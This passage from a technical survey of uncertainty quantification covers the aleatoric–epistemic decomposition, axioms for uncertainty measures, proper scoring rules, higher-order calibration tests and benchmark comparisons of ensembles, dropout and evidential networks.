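The bootstrap also doesn't guarantee the right width. Subsets that each contain 80% of one dataset overlap heavily, so they vary less than fresh datasets would. For a simple share of heads, the standard deviation over such subsets is half the standard deviation over fresh samples of the full size. With 10,000 tosses and θ = 0.9, it would be 0.0015 instead of 0.003. For neural networks, different starting weights add variation, but nobody has shown that this cancels the reduction from overlap. Shen and colleagues leave to future work a full analysis of how the spread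 shrinks with more data.

The distilled network also learns from the classifiers' predictions only on training images. The 100 classifiers might disagree strongly about an unfamiliar photograph, but the distilled network never learns from that disagreement and has to extrapolate. Keeping all 100 classifiers would avoid this, but each prediction would then require 100 forward passes.

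## Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts

Most decisions need less detail than Q contains. An engineer choosing which images to label wants to know how uncertain each label is, and how much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing θ. We can use Q to calculate that part by comparing the current uncertainty about the label with the uncertainty that would remain after learning θ. The calculation is the same whether Q came from counts, an ensemble or an evidential network.

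### The entropy split

In their paper on the *probly* software, Hofman and colleagues describe a split of entropy as the standard practice. The entropy of a vector of class probabilities is

H(θ) = −Σ_k θ_k log₂ θ_k

Its unit is the bit. Entropy is zero at a corner of the simplex and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, at the centre.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, H(θ̄). If the learner found out θ, the entropy would become H(θ). The learner does not know which θ it would find, so the measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the average of H(θ) under Q. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

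H(θ̄) = E_Q[H(θ)] + E_Q[KL(θ ‖ θ̄)]

To derive this, write out the last term, the average divergence of θ from its mean:

E_Q[Σ_k θ_k log₂(θ_k/θ̄_k)] = −E_Q[H(θ)] − Σ_k E_Q[θ_k] log₂ θ̄_k

Since E_Q[θ_k] = θ̄_k, the final sum, with its minus sign, is H(θ̄). A divergence is never negative, so learning θ cannot increase the label's entropy on average. The average divergence is called the mutual information between the label and θ. It measures how much we would learn about the label from knowing θ, which equals how much we would learn about θ from observing one label.

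The three distributions with a mean of one half all have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but they divide it differently.

| Q | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For an ensemble, averages over the members replace the averages over Q. Suppose three networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The entropies of these predictions are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65 bits. The mean prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits.

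For a Dirichlet distribution the average entropy has an exact formula. With m_k = α_k/α₀ and the digamma function ψ,

E_Q[H(θ)] = [ ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ_k m_k ψ(α_k + 1) ] / ln 2

If the parameters are whole numbers, one can replace each ψ(n + 1) with the sum 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, because the two differ by a constant that cancels. For Dir(9, 2, 1), the bracket is 3.103 − 2.122 − 0.250 − 0.083 = 0.648, and dividing by ln 2 gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.94 bits. The mean prediction (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) has an entropy of 1.04 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.11 bits when calculated from the unrounded values. Dir(90, 20, 10) has the same total uncertainty, but only 0.01 bits of it are epistemic.

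### The variance split

The label-wise paper by Sale and colleagues treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Code the label as 1 if it is class k and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance then gives

θ̄_k(1 − θ̄_k) = E_Q[θ_k(1 − θ_k)] + Var_Q(θ_k)

The left side is the total uncertainty about class k. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For the ensemble that predicts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the split is 0.25 = 0.143 + 0.107. The epistemic share is 43%, compared with 35% under the entropy split of the same predictions.

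Summing over the classes gives one set of numbers for the whole input. The summed aleatoric part is the probability that two labels for the same input disagree. The summed total is the probability that they would disagree if each were drawn independently from the mean prediction. For the ensemble, these are 0.29 and 0.50.

Measuring uncertainty separately for each class can be more useful. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on PET and CT scans to distinguish melanoma, lung cancer, lymphoma and no malignant lesion. For one patient with several tumours, the ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that an expert could label more examples of those two diseases instead of every class. This is a single image that illustrates how someone might use the measure, and it doesn't test whether the extra labels would help.

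The variance split is also practical for language models, for which training an ensemble may take too much compute. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate the epistemic part from how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in the weights, assuming that all the weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. Among their methods, the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts had the best average score for predicting which answers were correct on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite plausible but false answers. It scored only 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, and was close to guessing on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

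### What a measure should satisfy

Wimmer and colleagues proposed six axioms, A0 to A5, for judging such measures, and the label-wise paper added A6 and A7. Several of these axioms compare Q with a modified version. A mean-preserving spread adds zero-mean noise to each θ, which widens Q without changing its mean. A location shift moves all of Q by the same amount.

| Axiom | Requirement | Label-wise entropy | Label-wise variance |
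|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | No measure is negative | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero only for a point mass | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for a uniform Q | Total only | Total only |
| A3 | A mean-preserving spread raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Epistemic only | Epistemic only |
| A4 | A shift towards the centre raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Total only | Yes |
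| A5 | A location shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No | Yes |
| A6 | Aleatoric uncertainty is zero if all mass is at the corners | Yes | Yes |
| A7 | The whole is never more than the sum over two groups of classes | Yes | Yes |

With two classes, the label-wise entropy measures are twice the standard ones, so the failures in that column also apply to the standard entropy split. Total uncertainty satisfies only a weak version of A3, because it depends only on the mean and so a mean-preserving spread cannot change it.

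Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the failure of A5 with two uniform distributions of equal width, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85. They report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the integrals work out to 0.039 and 0.043 bits. A5 still fails, but by much less than their figures suggest. The direction of the change is still awkward, because epistemic uncertainty rises as Q moves away from ½ while total and aleatoric uncertainty fall.

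The aleatoric part of the entropy split, which is the average entropy, can violate A4 when Q is asymmetric. For example, if Q has a quarter of its mass at 0.90 and the rest at 0.30, its mean is 0.45. Raising both points by 0.05 moves the mean to ½, but the average entropy falls from 0.778 to 0.772 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information violates A3, which would be a more serious fault, because a measure of epistemic uncertainty should increase when Q spreads out. Their example moves from a distribution with half its mass at 0.45 and half at 0.95 to the uniform distribution. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a mean-preserving spread, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues later proved that a mean-preserving spread always increases mutual information. The mistaken claim still appears in recent papers, including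 one by Grünefeld and colleagues and *Not Just How Much, But Where* by Toure and Stephens (2026).

### Should a uniform distribution score highest?

Axiom A2 is the most disputed. Wimmer and colleagues regard a uniform Q as the usual representation of complete ignorance, and find it odd that its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.28 bits. The maximum, 1 bit, belongs to the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, even though a learner with that belief knows that the features determine the label. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

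Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Their axioms assign the highest epistemic uncertainty to the distribution that divides its mass equally among the corners. The only requirement for a uniform Q is that it have the highest total uncertainty.

A2 contradicts the strict form of A3, which is a strong argument for the second position. Any Q can be turned into a distribution with all its mass at the corners by moving each θ to the corner for a label drawn with the probabilities in θ. The average of these corners is θ itself, so the result is a mean-preserving spread of Q. For the uniform distribution with two classes, this spread has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. By A3 it must have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, which A2 rules out.

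It is better to drop A2 than A3, because without A3 a measure could stay the same when Q widens. The intuition behind A2 is still sound, but it concerns how Q represents ignorance. A uniform Q implies definite predictions, such as a 9% chance of ten positive labels in a row, which somebody who knew nothing would have no reason to make. No measure computed from Q can distinguish a learner that has reasons for those beliefs from one that chose the uniform distribution because it had nothing better.

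### The aleatoric estimate depends on the learner's ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues' second objection applies to both splits. The true aleatoric uncertainty is H(θ) at the true θ, but the estimate averages H(θ) over every θ the learner considers possible. When the learner knows little, the estimate mostly reflects that lack of knowledge.

Suppose θ is exactly 1 for some input, so every label is positive and the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. A learner that starts with a uniform prior and applies Bayes' rule would compute the following uncertainties, in bits.

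| Positive labels seen | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.006 |

After ten labels, 88% of the remaining uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although further labels will remove all of it. The share is even higher, 92%, under the variance split. A user who took "aleatoric" to mean "irreducible" would stop collecting data too early.

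The average entropy is a valid estimate given Q, because it would be correct on average over many inputs if θ were really drawn from Q. But for a single input it can be far too high or too low, and the learner cannot determine which.

Wimmer and colleagues also argue against treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum when learning starts. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then leaves zero for the aleatoric part, whatever its true value. They suggest treating the difference as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. This argument depends on A2, so anyone who rejects that axiom can keep the sum. The table above does not depend on A2.

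They found the same pattern in trained networks. Using Laplace approximations and ensembles of ten networks, they increased the training data for CIFAR10 and handwritten digits from 1% to 100% of the available images. In three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although the images had not changed. In another experiment they trained both methods to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the extra uncertainty was in the epistemic part, whereas with the ensemble it was divided between the two. So the method that produces Q can affect the split as much as the image does.

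*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the aleatoric part as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the epistemic part as an estimate of the uncertainty that data would remove. In simple models where exact calculation is possible, mutual information, the epistemic part, was a poor estimate of this long-run reduction when there were few observations. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters.

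This helps explain a puzzle in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. In some experiments, total entropy predicted the long-run reduction better than mutual information did, yet choosing examples by mutual information produced better classifiers. The algorithm acquires labels one at a time, so the short-run estimate of how much it will learn from the next label matters more.

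The same paper proposes calculating the expected reduction in uncertainty directly. This requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for gathering data, because whether the uncertainty shrinks can depend on the plan. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also rejects defining epistemic uncertainty by whether it can be reduced, and describes observations whose net value is negative.

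### Deriving the measures from a loss

Entropy and variance are two cases of a general construction. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, start from a loss that scores a predicted vector against the observed label. The loss must be proper, meaning that reporting one's true beliefs minimises the expected loss. Then:

- Total uncertainty is the expected loss of predicting θ̄.
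- Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the learner finds out θ before predicting.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, or how much finding out θ would be expected to save.

The log loss gives the entropy split. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the label, gives the variance split summed over the classes. The zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, gives

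1 − max_k θ̄_k = E_Q[1 − max_k θ_k] + E_Q[max_k θ_k − θ_j]

where j is the most probable class under the mean prediction. For the ensemble that predicts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the results are:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Zero–one | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The zero–one version has a direct practical meaning. Recall the person who wins $100 for guessing a label correctly. Under a uniform Q, the epistemic part is 0.25, so knowing θ exactly would be worth $25. That is the most this person should pay for any number of other labels for the same input. (The first one was worth about $17.)

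Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use the same idea to explain why the measures behave differently. They show that the entropy and variance splits are both laws of total variance, with different ways of measuring distance between predictions. Squared distance is the same everywhere on the simplex, while the distance behind the log loss grows near the edges. For a narrow Q with two classes and mean μ, mutual information in natural-log units is approximately

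Var(θ) / [2μ(1 − μ)]

The same variance therefore counts about five times as much at a mean of 0.95 as at 0.5. This makes sense for a log loss, because moving from 0.93 to 0.97 more than halves the probability of the other class. Alamri and colleagues prove that a measure from this family is unaffected by location shifts only if its loss is quadratic. Accepting Axiom A5 for this family therefore means choosing a quadratic loss, and someone who cares about rare but serious errors has good reason to reject the axiom.

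Their full decomposition has a third term, which they call grounding, for the discrepancy between the mean prediction and the true θ. Nobody can compute it from Q. When every member of an ensemble makes the same confident mistake, the error is entirely in this term.

### Distances to reference distributions

Sale, Bengs and colleagues take a geometric approach. They ask how far one would have to move the mass of Q to reach a distribution that lacks a given kind of uncertainty. For total uncertainty, the target is a point mass at the nearest corner. For aleatoric uncertainty, it is any distribution with all its mass at the corners, and for epistemic uncertainty, it is a point mass anywhere. With the Wasserstein distance, the three measures are

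total = 1 − max_k θ̄_k

aleatoric = E_Q[1 − max_k θ_k]

epistemic = ½ min_q E_Q[Σ_k |θ_k − q_k|]

where q ranges over the simplex. The first two are the same as under the zero–one loss, but the third differs. Suppose two networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Both favour class 1, so the zero–one loss gives no epistemic uncertainty, while the distance gives 0.1. The total and aleatoric values are both 0.2, so here the parts add up to more than the total.

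Sale and colleagues prove that these measures satisfy all the axioms on their own list, but only with the weak form of the axiom on mean-preserving spreads. For example, if Q has half its mass at 0.3 and half at 0.7, spreading that mass evenly over 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 widens Q and raises its variance from 0.04 to 0.05, but the distance measure stays at 0.2. For a Dirichlet distribution, the total is simple to compute, but the aleatoric part needs simulation and the epistemic part needs a numerical search.

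Schweighofer and colleagues propose comparing two independent draws from Q with each other instead of comparing each draw with the mean. This makes total uncertainty sensitive to the spread of Q, but both total and epistemic uncertainty can be infinite, for example when two members of an ensemble are certain of different classes.

### Contributions from each class

A single epistemic number does not show which classes the learner is unsure about. Toure and Stephens point out that mutual information is already a sum over classes, in which class k contributes E_Q[θ_k log(θ_k/θ̄_k)]. They approximate this contribution by

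C_k = Var(θ_k) / (2θ̄_k)

in natural-log units. The division matters for rare classes. A class with a mean probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, however much the networks disagree about it, so plain variance tends to rank it below common classes.

For Dir(9, 2, 1), the variances are 0.014, 0.011 and 0.006, so class 1 appears to be the most uncertain. The values of C_k are 0.010, 0.032 and 0.035, which reverses the order. But for any Dirichlet distribution, C_k equals (1 − θ̄_k)/[2(α₀ + 1)]. Since α₀ is the same for every class, ranking the classes from highest to lowest C_k just orders them from least to most probable. Per-class measures add information only when Q can have a different width for each class, as it can in an ensemble.

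Toure and Stephens tested the idea on 39,970 photographs of retinas, graded for damage from diabetes. The classifier could refer its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Toure and Stephens measured how often it graded a serious case as safe among the cases it kept, and combined the results for all possible numbers of referrals into one score, where lower is better. Ranking cases by the largest C_k among the serious grades scored 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information and 0.650 for the summed variance of the serious grades.

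Part of this advantage comes from specifying which grades are serious, information that ordinary mutual information does not use. Mutual information computed separately for each serious grade is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.452. The result also depended on how Q was produced. With Monte Carlo dropout, the advantage over mutual information nearly vanished, at 0.419 against 0.425. A more elaborate score, designed to detect probability moving between safe and serious grades, did best in that case.

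The approximation is good when the predictions are close together. To detect failures, Toure and Stephens check whether the distribution of each class probability is skewed, but this check misses symmetric disagreement. For example, when Q has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, the distribution is symmetric, yet the approximate contributions add up to 0.72 bits instead of 1. The exact contributions take hardly any more work to compute and are safer for dividing up the mutual information, although they too become small for rare classes.

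### Choosing a measure for a decision

If a classifier must either answer or abstain, total uncertainty is the right criterion, because it is the expected loss as judged by Q, and the user wants to withhold the predictions for which that loss is highest. Hofman and colleagues prove that the measure should come from the same loss that the user wants to keep low. They confirmed this with a random forest that classified forest cover types. When the goal was to avoid wrong labels, ranking by 1 − max_k θ̄_k worked noticeably better than ranking by entropy. With two classes, the choice of loss does not matter, because all three losses rank the inputs in the same order.

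Many papers also draw such curves for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues find this questionable because neither is meant for this task. A classifier that knows the classes are equally likely has no epistemic uncertainty, but it should still abstain if it has to avoid mistakes.

Epistemic uncertainty matters when the user can gather more information. Hofman and colleagues tested active learning on several image datasets, including medical ones, and got the best accuracy when they chose examples using the zero–one version of epistemic uncertainty. A possible reason can be seen in two small ensembles. In the first, the networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and in the second, 0.55 and 0.45.

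| Predictions | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Zero–one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Mutual information and variance are higher for the first input, where the networks differ more in their probabilities. But the networks all predict the same label there, so finding out which one is right would not change the prediction, whereas for the second input it might. A user who needs accurate probabilities, for instance to set insurance premiums, should still prioritise the first input.

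No loss is an obvious choice for recognising unfamiliar inputs, so the choice has to be based on experience. Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble trained on CIFAR10 with images of house numbers, and obtained detection scores of 0.872 for mutual information, 0.868 for the Brier version and 0.776 for the zero–one version. Networks can agree on the most probable class for a strange image but disagree about its probability, and the zero–one version does not measure that disagreement. Sale and colleagues also found little difference between entropy and variance on this task.

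When errors on one class do much more harm than errors on others, the most direct solution is a loss that weights errors by their harm. If missing a disease is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, treatment is the best decision when the probability of disease exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If an ensemble's predictions range from 1% to 15%, learning the true probability could change the decision, so another test may be worthwhile. If they range from 40% to 90%, the spread is much larger, but every prediction is high enough to justify treatment.

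## Testing a second-order distribution when only labels are observed

The measures in the previous section all take Q as given. If Q is too narrow, they understate epistemic uncertainty, and no further calculation from Q alone can reveal the error. We can test an ordinary forecast by counting outcomes, since it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. But Q describes the class probabilities θ, which we don't observe.

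### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss that compares a reported probability with the label that occurs. Suppose a learner believes that a positive label has probability 0.7, and reports r. Under squared error, it expects a loss of

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

which is lowest, at 0.21, when r = 0.7. Under absolute error it expects 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is lowest when r = 1, so the learner does better to exaggerate. Squared error is strictly proper, meaning that the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other. The log loss is strictly proper too, while absolute error is not proper at all. Strictly proper losses allow ordinary classifiers to learn probabilities from labels. Averaged over enough labels, the loss is lowest at the true θ, even though each label is only a 0 or a 1.

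For second-order predictions, let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the distribution R when the label is y. As with the payoff of a single bet, the expected loss for a learner that believes Q depends on Q only through its mean:

E_Q[Σ_y θ_y L(R, y)] = Σ_y θ̄_y L(R, y)

A learner that is sure θ = ½ and one that believes the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed therefore expect the same loss from every report, so the same reports are best for both. Under a strictly proper loss, their best reports would differ, so no loss computed from single labels can be strictly proper for Q.

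Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) introduced this framework and aimed to prove a stronger result, that no reasonable loss is even proper. A loss is proper if an honest report achieves the lowest expected loss, possibly tied with other reports. Their theorem for classification has two cases, and they acknowledge that these do not cover every loss.

One case covers losses that can be lower for a Q that gives the observed label less probability, subject to a limit on how differently the loss treats the other labels. Penalties that pull Q towards a flat distribution can have this effect. For example, when the loss is the outer log loss plus the divergence of Q from a flat distribution, at full weight, a learner whose belief is Beta(200, 1) has an expected loss of 4.34 if it reports that belief, but 0.70 if it reports the much wider Beta(2, 1).

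The other case covers nearly continuous losses that are always lower for whichever Q gives the observed label the higher mean probability. The theorem is wrong here as stated in the January 2023 version. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets these conditions but is still proper, because no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The proof requires a Q whose mean lies below a certain bound, but the bound depends on the same Q. For squared error, the bound is half the mean, and no positive mean is less than half of itself. This mistake does not show that second-order losses work, because squared error is the same for every Q with the right mean and so gives no reason to report the right width.

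Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that the learner sees labels but never values of θ, the same obstacle they had identified for the coin. The direct tests get around this by comparing Q with the values of θ across a group of inputs and by collecting more than one label for each input.

### Higher-order calibration

Inputs for which a classifier outputs the same Q can have different true class probabilities θ. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues call the classifier higher-order calibrated if, for every Q it outputs, the distribution of θ across those inputs is Q. If Q is uniform, for example, θ should be below 0.1 for a tenth of the inputs. An approximate version allows a Wasserstein distance of up to ε between the two distributions.

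Several labels per input make this partly testable. With two labels each, the three distributions that have a mean of one half lead to different patterns:

| True θ in the group | Both positive | One of each | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ for every input | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0 for half, 1 for the rest | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With k labels per input, one can compare the predicted and actual distributions of the share of positive labels. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if these differ by at most ε, then for every i up to k, the average of θ^i implied by the prediction is within iε/2 of the true average. The mean of θ is then off by at most ε/2 and the average of θ² by at most ε, so the variance is off by at most 2ε.

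Two labels per input determine only the mean and variance of Q. A Q with half its mass at 0.21 and half at 0.79 has nearly the same mean and variance as the uniform distribution, so two labels per input are not enough to distinguish them. A third label doesn't help, because both distributions are symmetric about 0.5. With four labels, the chance that all are positive is 0.200 under the uniform distribution and 0.196 under the two-point distribution, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 35,000 inputs.

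The definition also depends on how the classifier groups its inputs. A classifier that gives every photograph the same Q is perfectly calibrated if Q is the distribution of θ over all photographs, but it provides no information about any particular one. If every input instead has its own Q, each group contains a single θ, so Q is calibrated only if it is a point mass at that θ.

A learner that has seen one coin land heads in three of four flips would fail this test if it reported Beta(4, 2), the correct posterior from a uniform prior. It would pass across many coins with the same record if the biases of all the coins were uniformly distributed. Higher-order calibration therefore tests whether the reported distribution matches how θ varies among inputs that the classifier treats alike, not whether the classifier has drawn the right conclusion about one input from the available data.

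That is still enough for some decisions. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, consider a system that can use a model's prediction, consult an oracle that knows θ, or abstain. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for consulting and 0.4 for abstaining, and the loss is the squared error summed over two classes. If the mean of Q is ½, the model's prediction has an expected loss of 0.5, however wide Q is.

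| Q | Cheap prediction | Oracle, including its cost | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at ½ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Consult |

Peale and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated predictor allows nearly the best choices possible from the cheap model's prediction alone. The guarantee holds for any costs and any bounded proper loss, without retraining. In their experiments, the method helped when aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were not too correlated. In some other cases, it was not much better than simpler rules.

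### Why pairs of labels reveal the variance

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two labels for the same input, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and independent given θ. Their product is 1 only if both are positive, which has probability θ². Over a group of inputs,

E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ)

So the covariance of the two labels equals the variance of θ. With more than two classes, the same calculation for each pair of classes gives all the variances and covariances of the class probabilities.

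Suppose a classifier outputs a uniform Q for 1,000 inputs, each with two labels. The two labels should agree for about 667 inputs. If they agree for only 520, and half of all the labels are positive, the variance of θ is about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.008. The uniform Q has a variance of 0.083, so it is much too wide.

In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two labels for the same input. A strictly proper loss on the pair is lowest on average when the model predicts the true joint probabilities, which also give the probability of the second label given the first. If θ has mean m and variance v, a positive first label raises the probability of a positive second label from m to m + v/m. For an expert who already knows θ, v is zero, so seeing the first label would not change their prediction for the second.

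This avoids the impossibility result because the expected loss now depends on the means of both θ and θ². It still cannot distinguish two second-order distributions with the same mean and variance.

The labels must also be independent given θ. Suppose every input is a toss-up, but in a tenth of the pairs both labels come from one person who repeats the first answer. The labels then agree 55% of the time instead of 50%, which looks like a variance of 0.025 in θ, or a standard deviation of 0.16. Careless data collection can therefore make it look as if θ is uncertain when it is known to be 0.5.

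### How many pairs a test needs

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, study how accurately pairs can measure miscalibration. They consider two-class predictors that output a mean m and a variance σ², and define the second-order calibration error as

E|η₁ − m| + E|η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

where η₁ and η₂ are the true averages of θ and θ² among inputs with the same output. If the error is zero, σ² is the actual variance of θ in each group.

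Most networks give almost every input a slightly different output, so the groups contain one input each. Without further assumptions, the worst-case error of any estimate need not shrink with more data. Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to m and σ² and using the noisy outputs in place of the originals. The noise mixes inputs with similar outputs, which makes η₁ and η₂ very smooth functions of the noisy output, so simple polynomials can approximate them. The method fits one polynomial to the first label of each pair and another to the product of the two labels.

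With n pairs and a fixed amount of noise, the error of this estimate is at most of order (log n)^1.5/√n. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order 1/√n, so this one is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pairs. The result applies only to the noisy predictor. If a predictor has a fixed, finite set of outputs, simple averages within each group achieve the 1/√n rate.

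The two polynomials can also correct the predictor by replacing m with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². To test this on artificial data, Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples. Correcting the ensemble's variance with 20,000 pairs raised its correlation with the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the average calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

Another simulation shows why the size of σ² matters as well as the ranking. A clinic can refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists at a cost of 0.06. For patients with m = ½, the expected gain from a referral is 2σ² − 0.06. Some of these patients had θ near ½, while others had a hidden subtype that put θ at 0.12 or 0.88. Referring a patient with a hidden subtype gained about 0.23. The uncorrected variances ranked the patients correctly but were too small for the hidden subtypes. They worked well when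 the clinic referred everyone with a positive expected gain, but when it required an expected gain of about 0.06, it missed every patient with a hidden subtype.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test that needs only one label per input. A two-class predictor is epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same Q, the share of positive labels equals the mean of Q. Ordinary calibration pools all inputs whose Q has the same mean, which can hide errors. Suppose 100 inputs have a narrow Q with a mean of 0.7 and 80 positive labels, while another 100 have a wide Q with the same mean and 60 positive labels. The pooled share is 70%, so the predictor passes the ordinary calibration test, but it fails Hoarau's test on both groups.

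Hoarau also gives an equivalent condition that appears to test the width. If r is the actual share of positive labels in a group, the average squared distance between r and draws from Q must equal the variance of Q. He interprets this as a match between the reported epistemic uncertainty and the actual error. But for any Q with mean m,

E_Q[(r − θ)²] = (r − m)² + Var_Q(θ)

The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, leaving r = m. For a group of toss-ups, a point mass at ½, a uniform distribution, and a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 would all pass.

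The test therefore checks only the mean within each group, so a predictor can pass with any spread around it. This agrees with Hoarau's theorem that, for an epistemically calibrated predictor, once the mean is known, the spread of Q gives no further information about a label.

He estimates the error by dividing the inputs into cells according to the predictions of every ensemble member. With a regular grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. On CIFAR10, random forests had the largest error among the methods whose uncertainty is a variance. Monte Carlo dropout did fairly well, as did DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units. These results are evidence about the methods' mean predictions. The check is still useful because a predictor that fails it cannot be higher-order calibrated.

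### Abstaining from uncertain predictions

Most researchers test Q indirectly, by checking whether its uncertainty measures help with a task. The *probly* benchmark of November 2026, by Hofman and colleagues, compares more than 20 methods on three such tasks. They adapted a pretrained 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and trained an 18-layer network from scratch for CIFAR10. Each ensemble had ten members, and the scores for the first two tasks are averages over three runs.

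In selective prediction, the classifier abstains on the inputs with the highest total uncertainty. The score is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rates of abstention. The table also gives scores for using epistemic uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar images, a task on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | ImageNet, abstaining | ImageNet, unfamiliar images | CIFAR10, abstaining | CIFAR10, unfamiliar images |
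|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
| Original EDL | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.887 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.952 |

Both evidential methods did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction on both datasets. Every method in the table except the credal wrapper ranked the images by a quantity that depends only on the mean prediction, so the low scores mean that evidential training produced worse mean predictions. They are not evidence that the evidential methods' Q has the wrong width.

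The selective prediction score also depends on accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time scores about 0.80 even if it abstains at random, so an ensemble can raise its score by making fewer mistakes. Selective prediction is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, though it works well for someone who needs a classifier that abstains well.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection does use the spread of Q. For ImageNet, the unfamiliar images in the table are textures and photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. For CIFAR10, they are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Most of the top-ranked methods were based on ensembles, and the evidential methods again did worse than a single network. The natural posterior network scored 0.220 on CIFAR10, so it usually assigned more uncertainty to familiar images than to unfamiliar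 ones.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to each class and measures epistemic uncertainty by the range of entropies possible within those limits. On CIFAR10, this change of measure raised the score from 0.928 to 0.952, a larger gain than going from a single network to an ensemble.

Hofman and colleagues also varied the measure while keeping Q fixed. With Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR10, mutual information scored 0.898 for recognising house numbers, the Brier version scored 0.869, and the zero–one version scored 0.633. The choice of measure hardly mattered for selective prediction. A poor detection score could therefore be due to either Q or the measure, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

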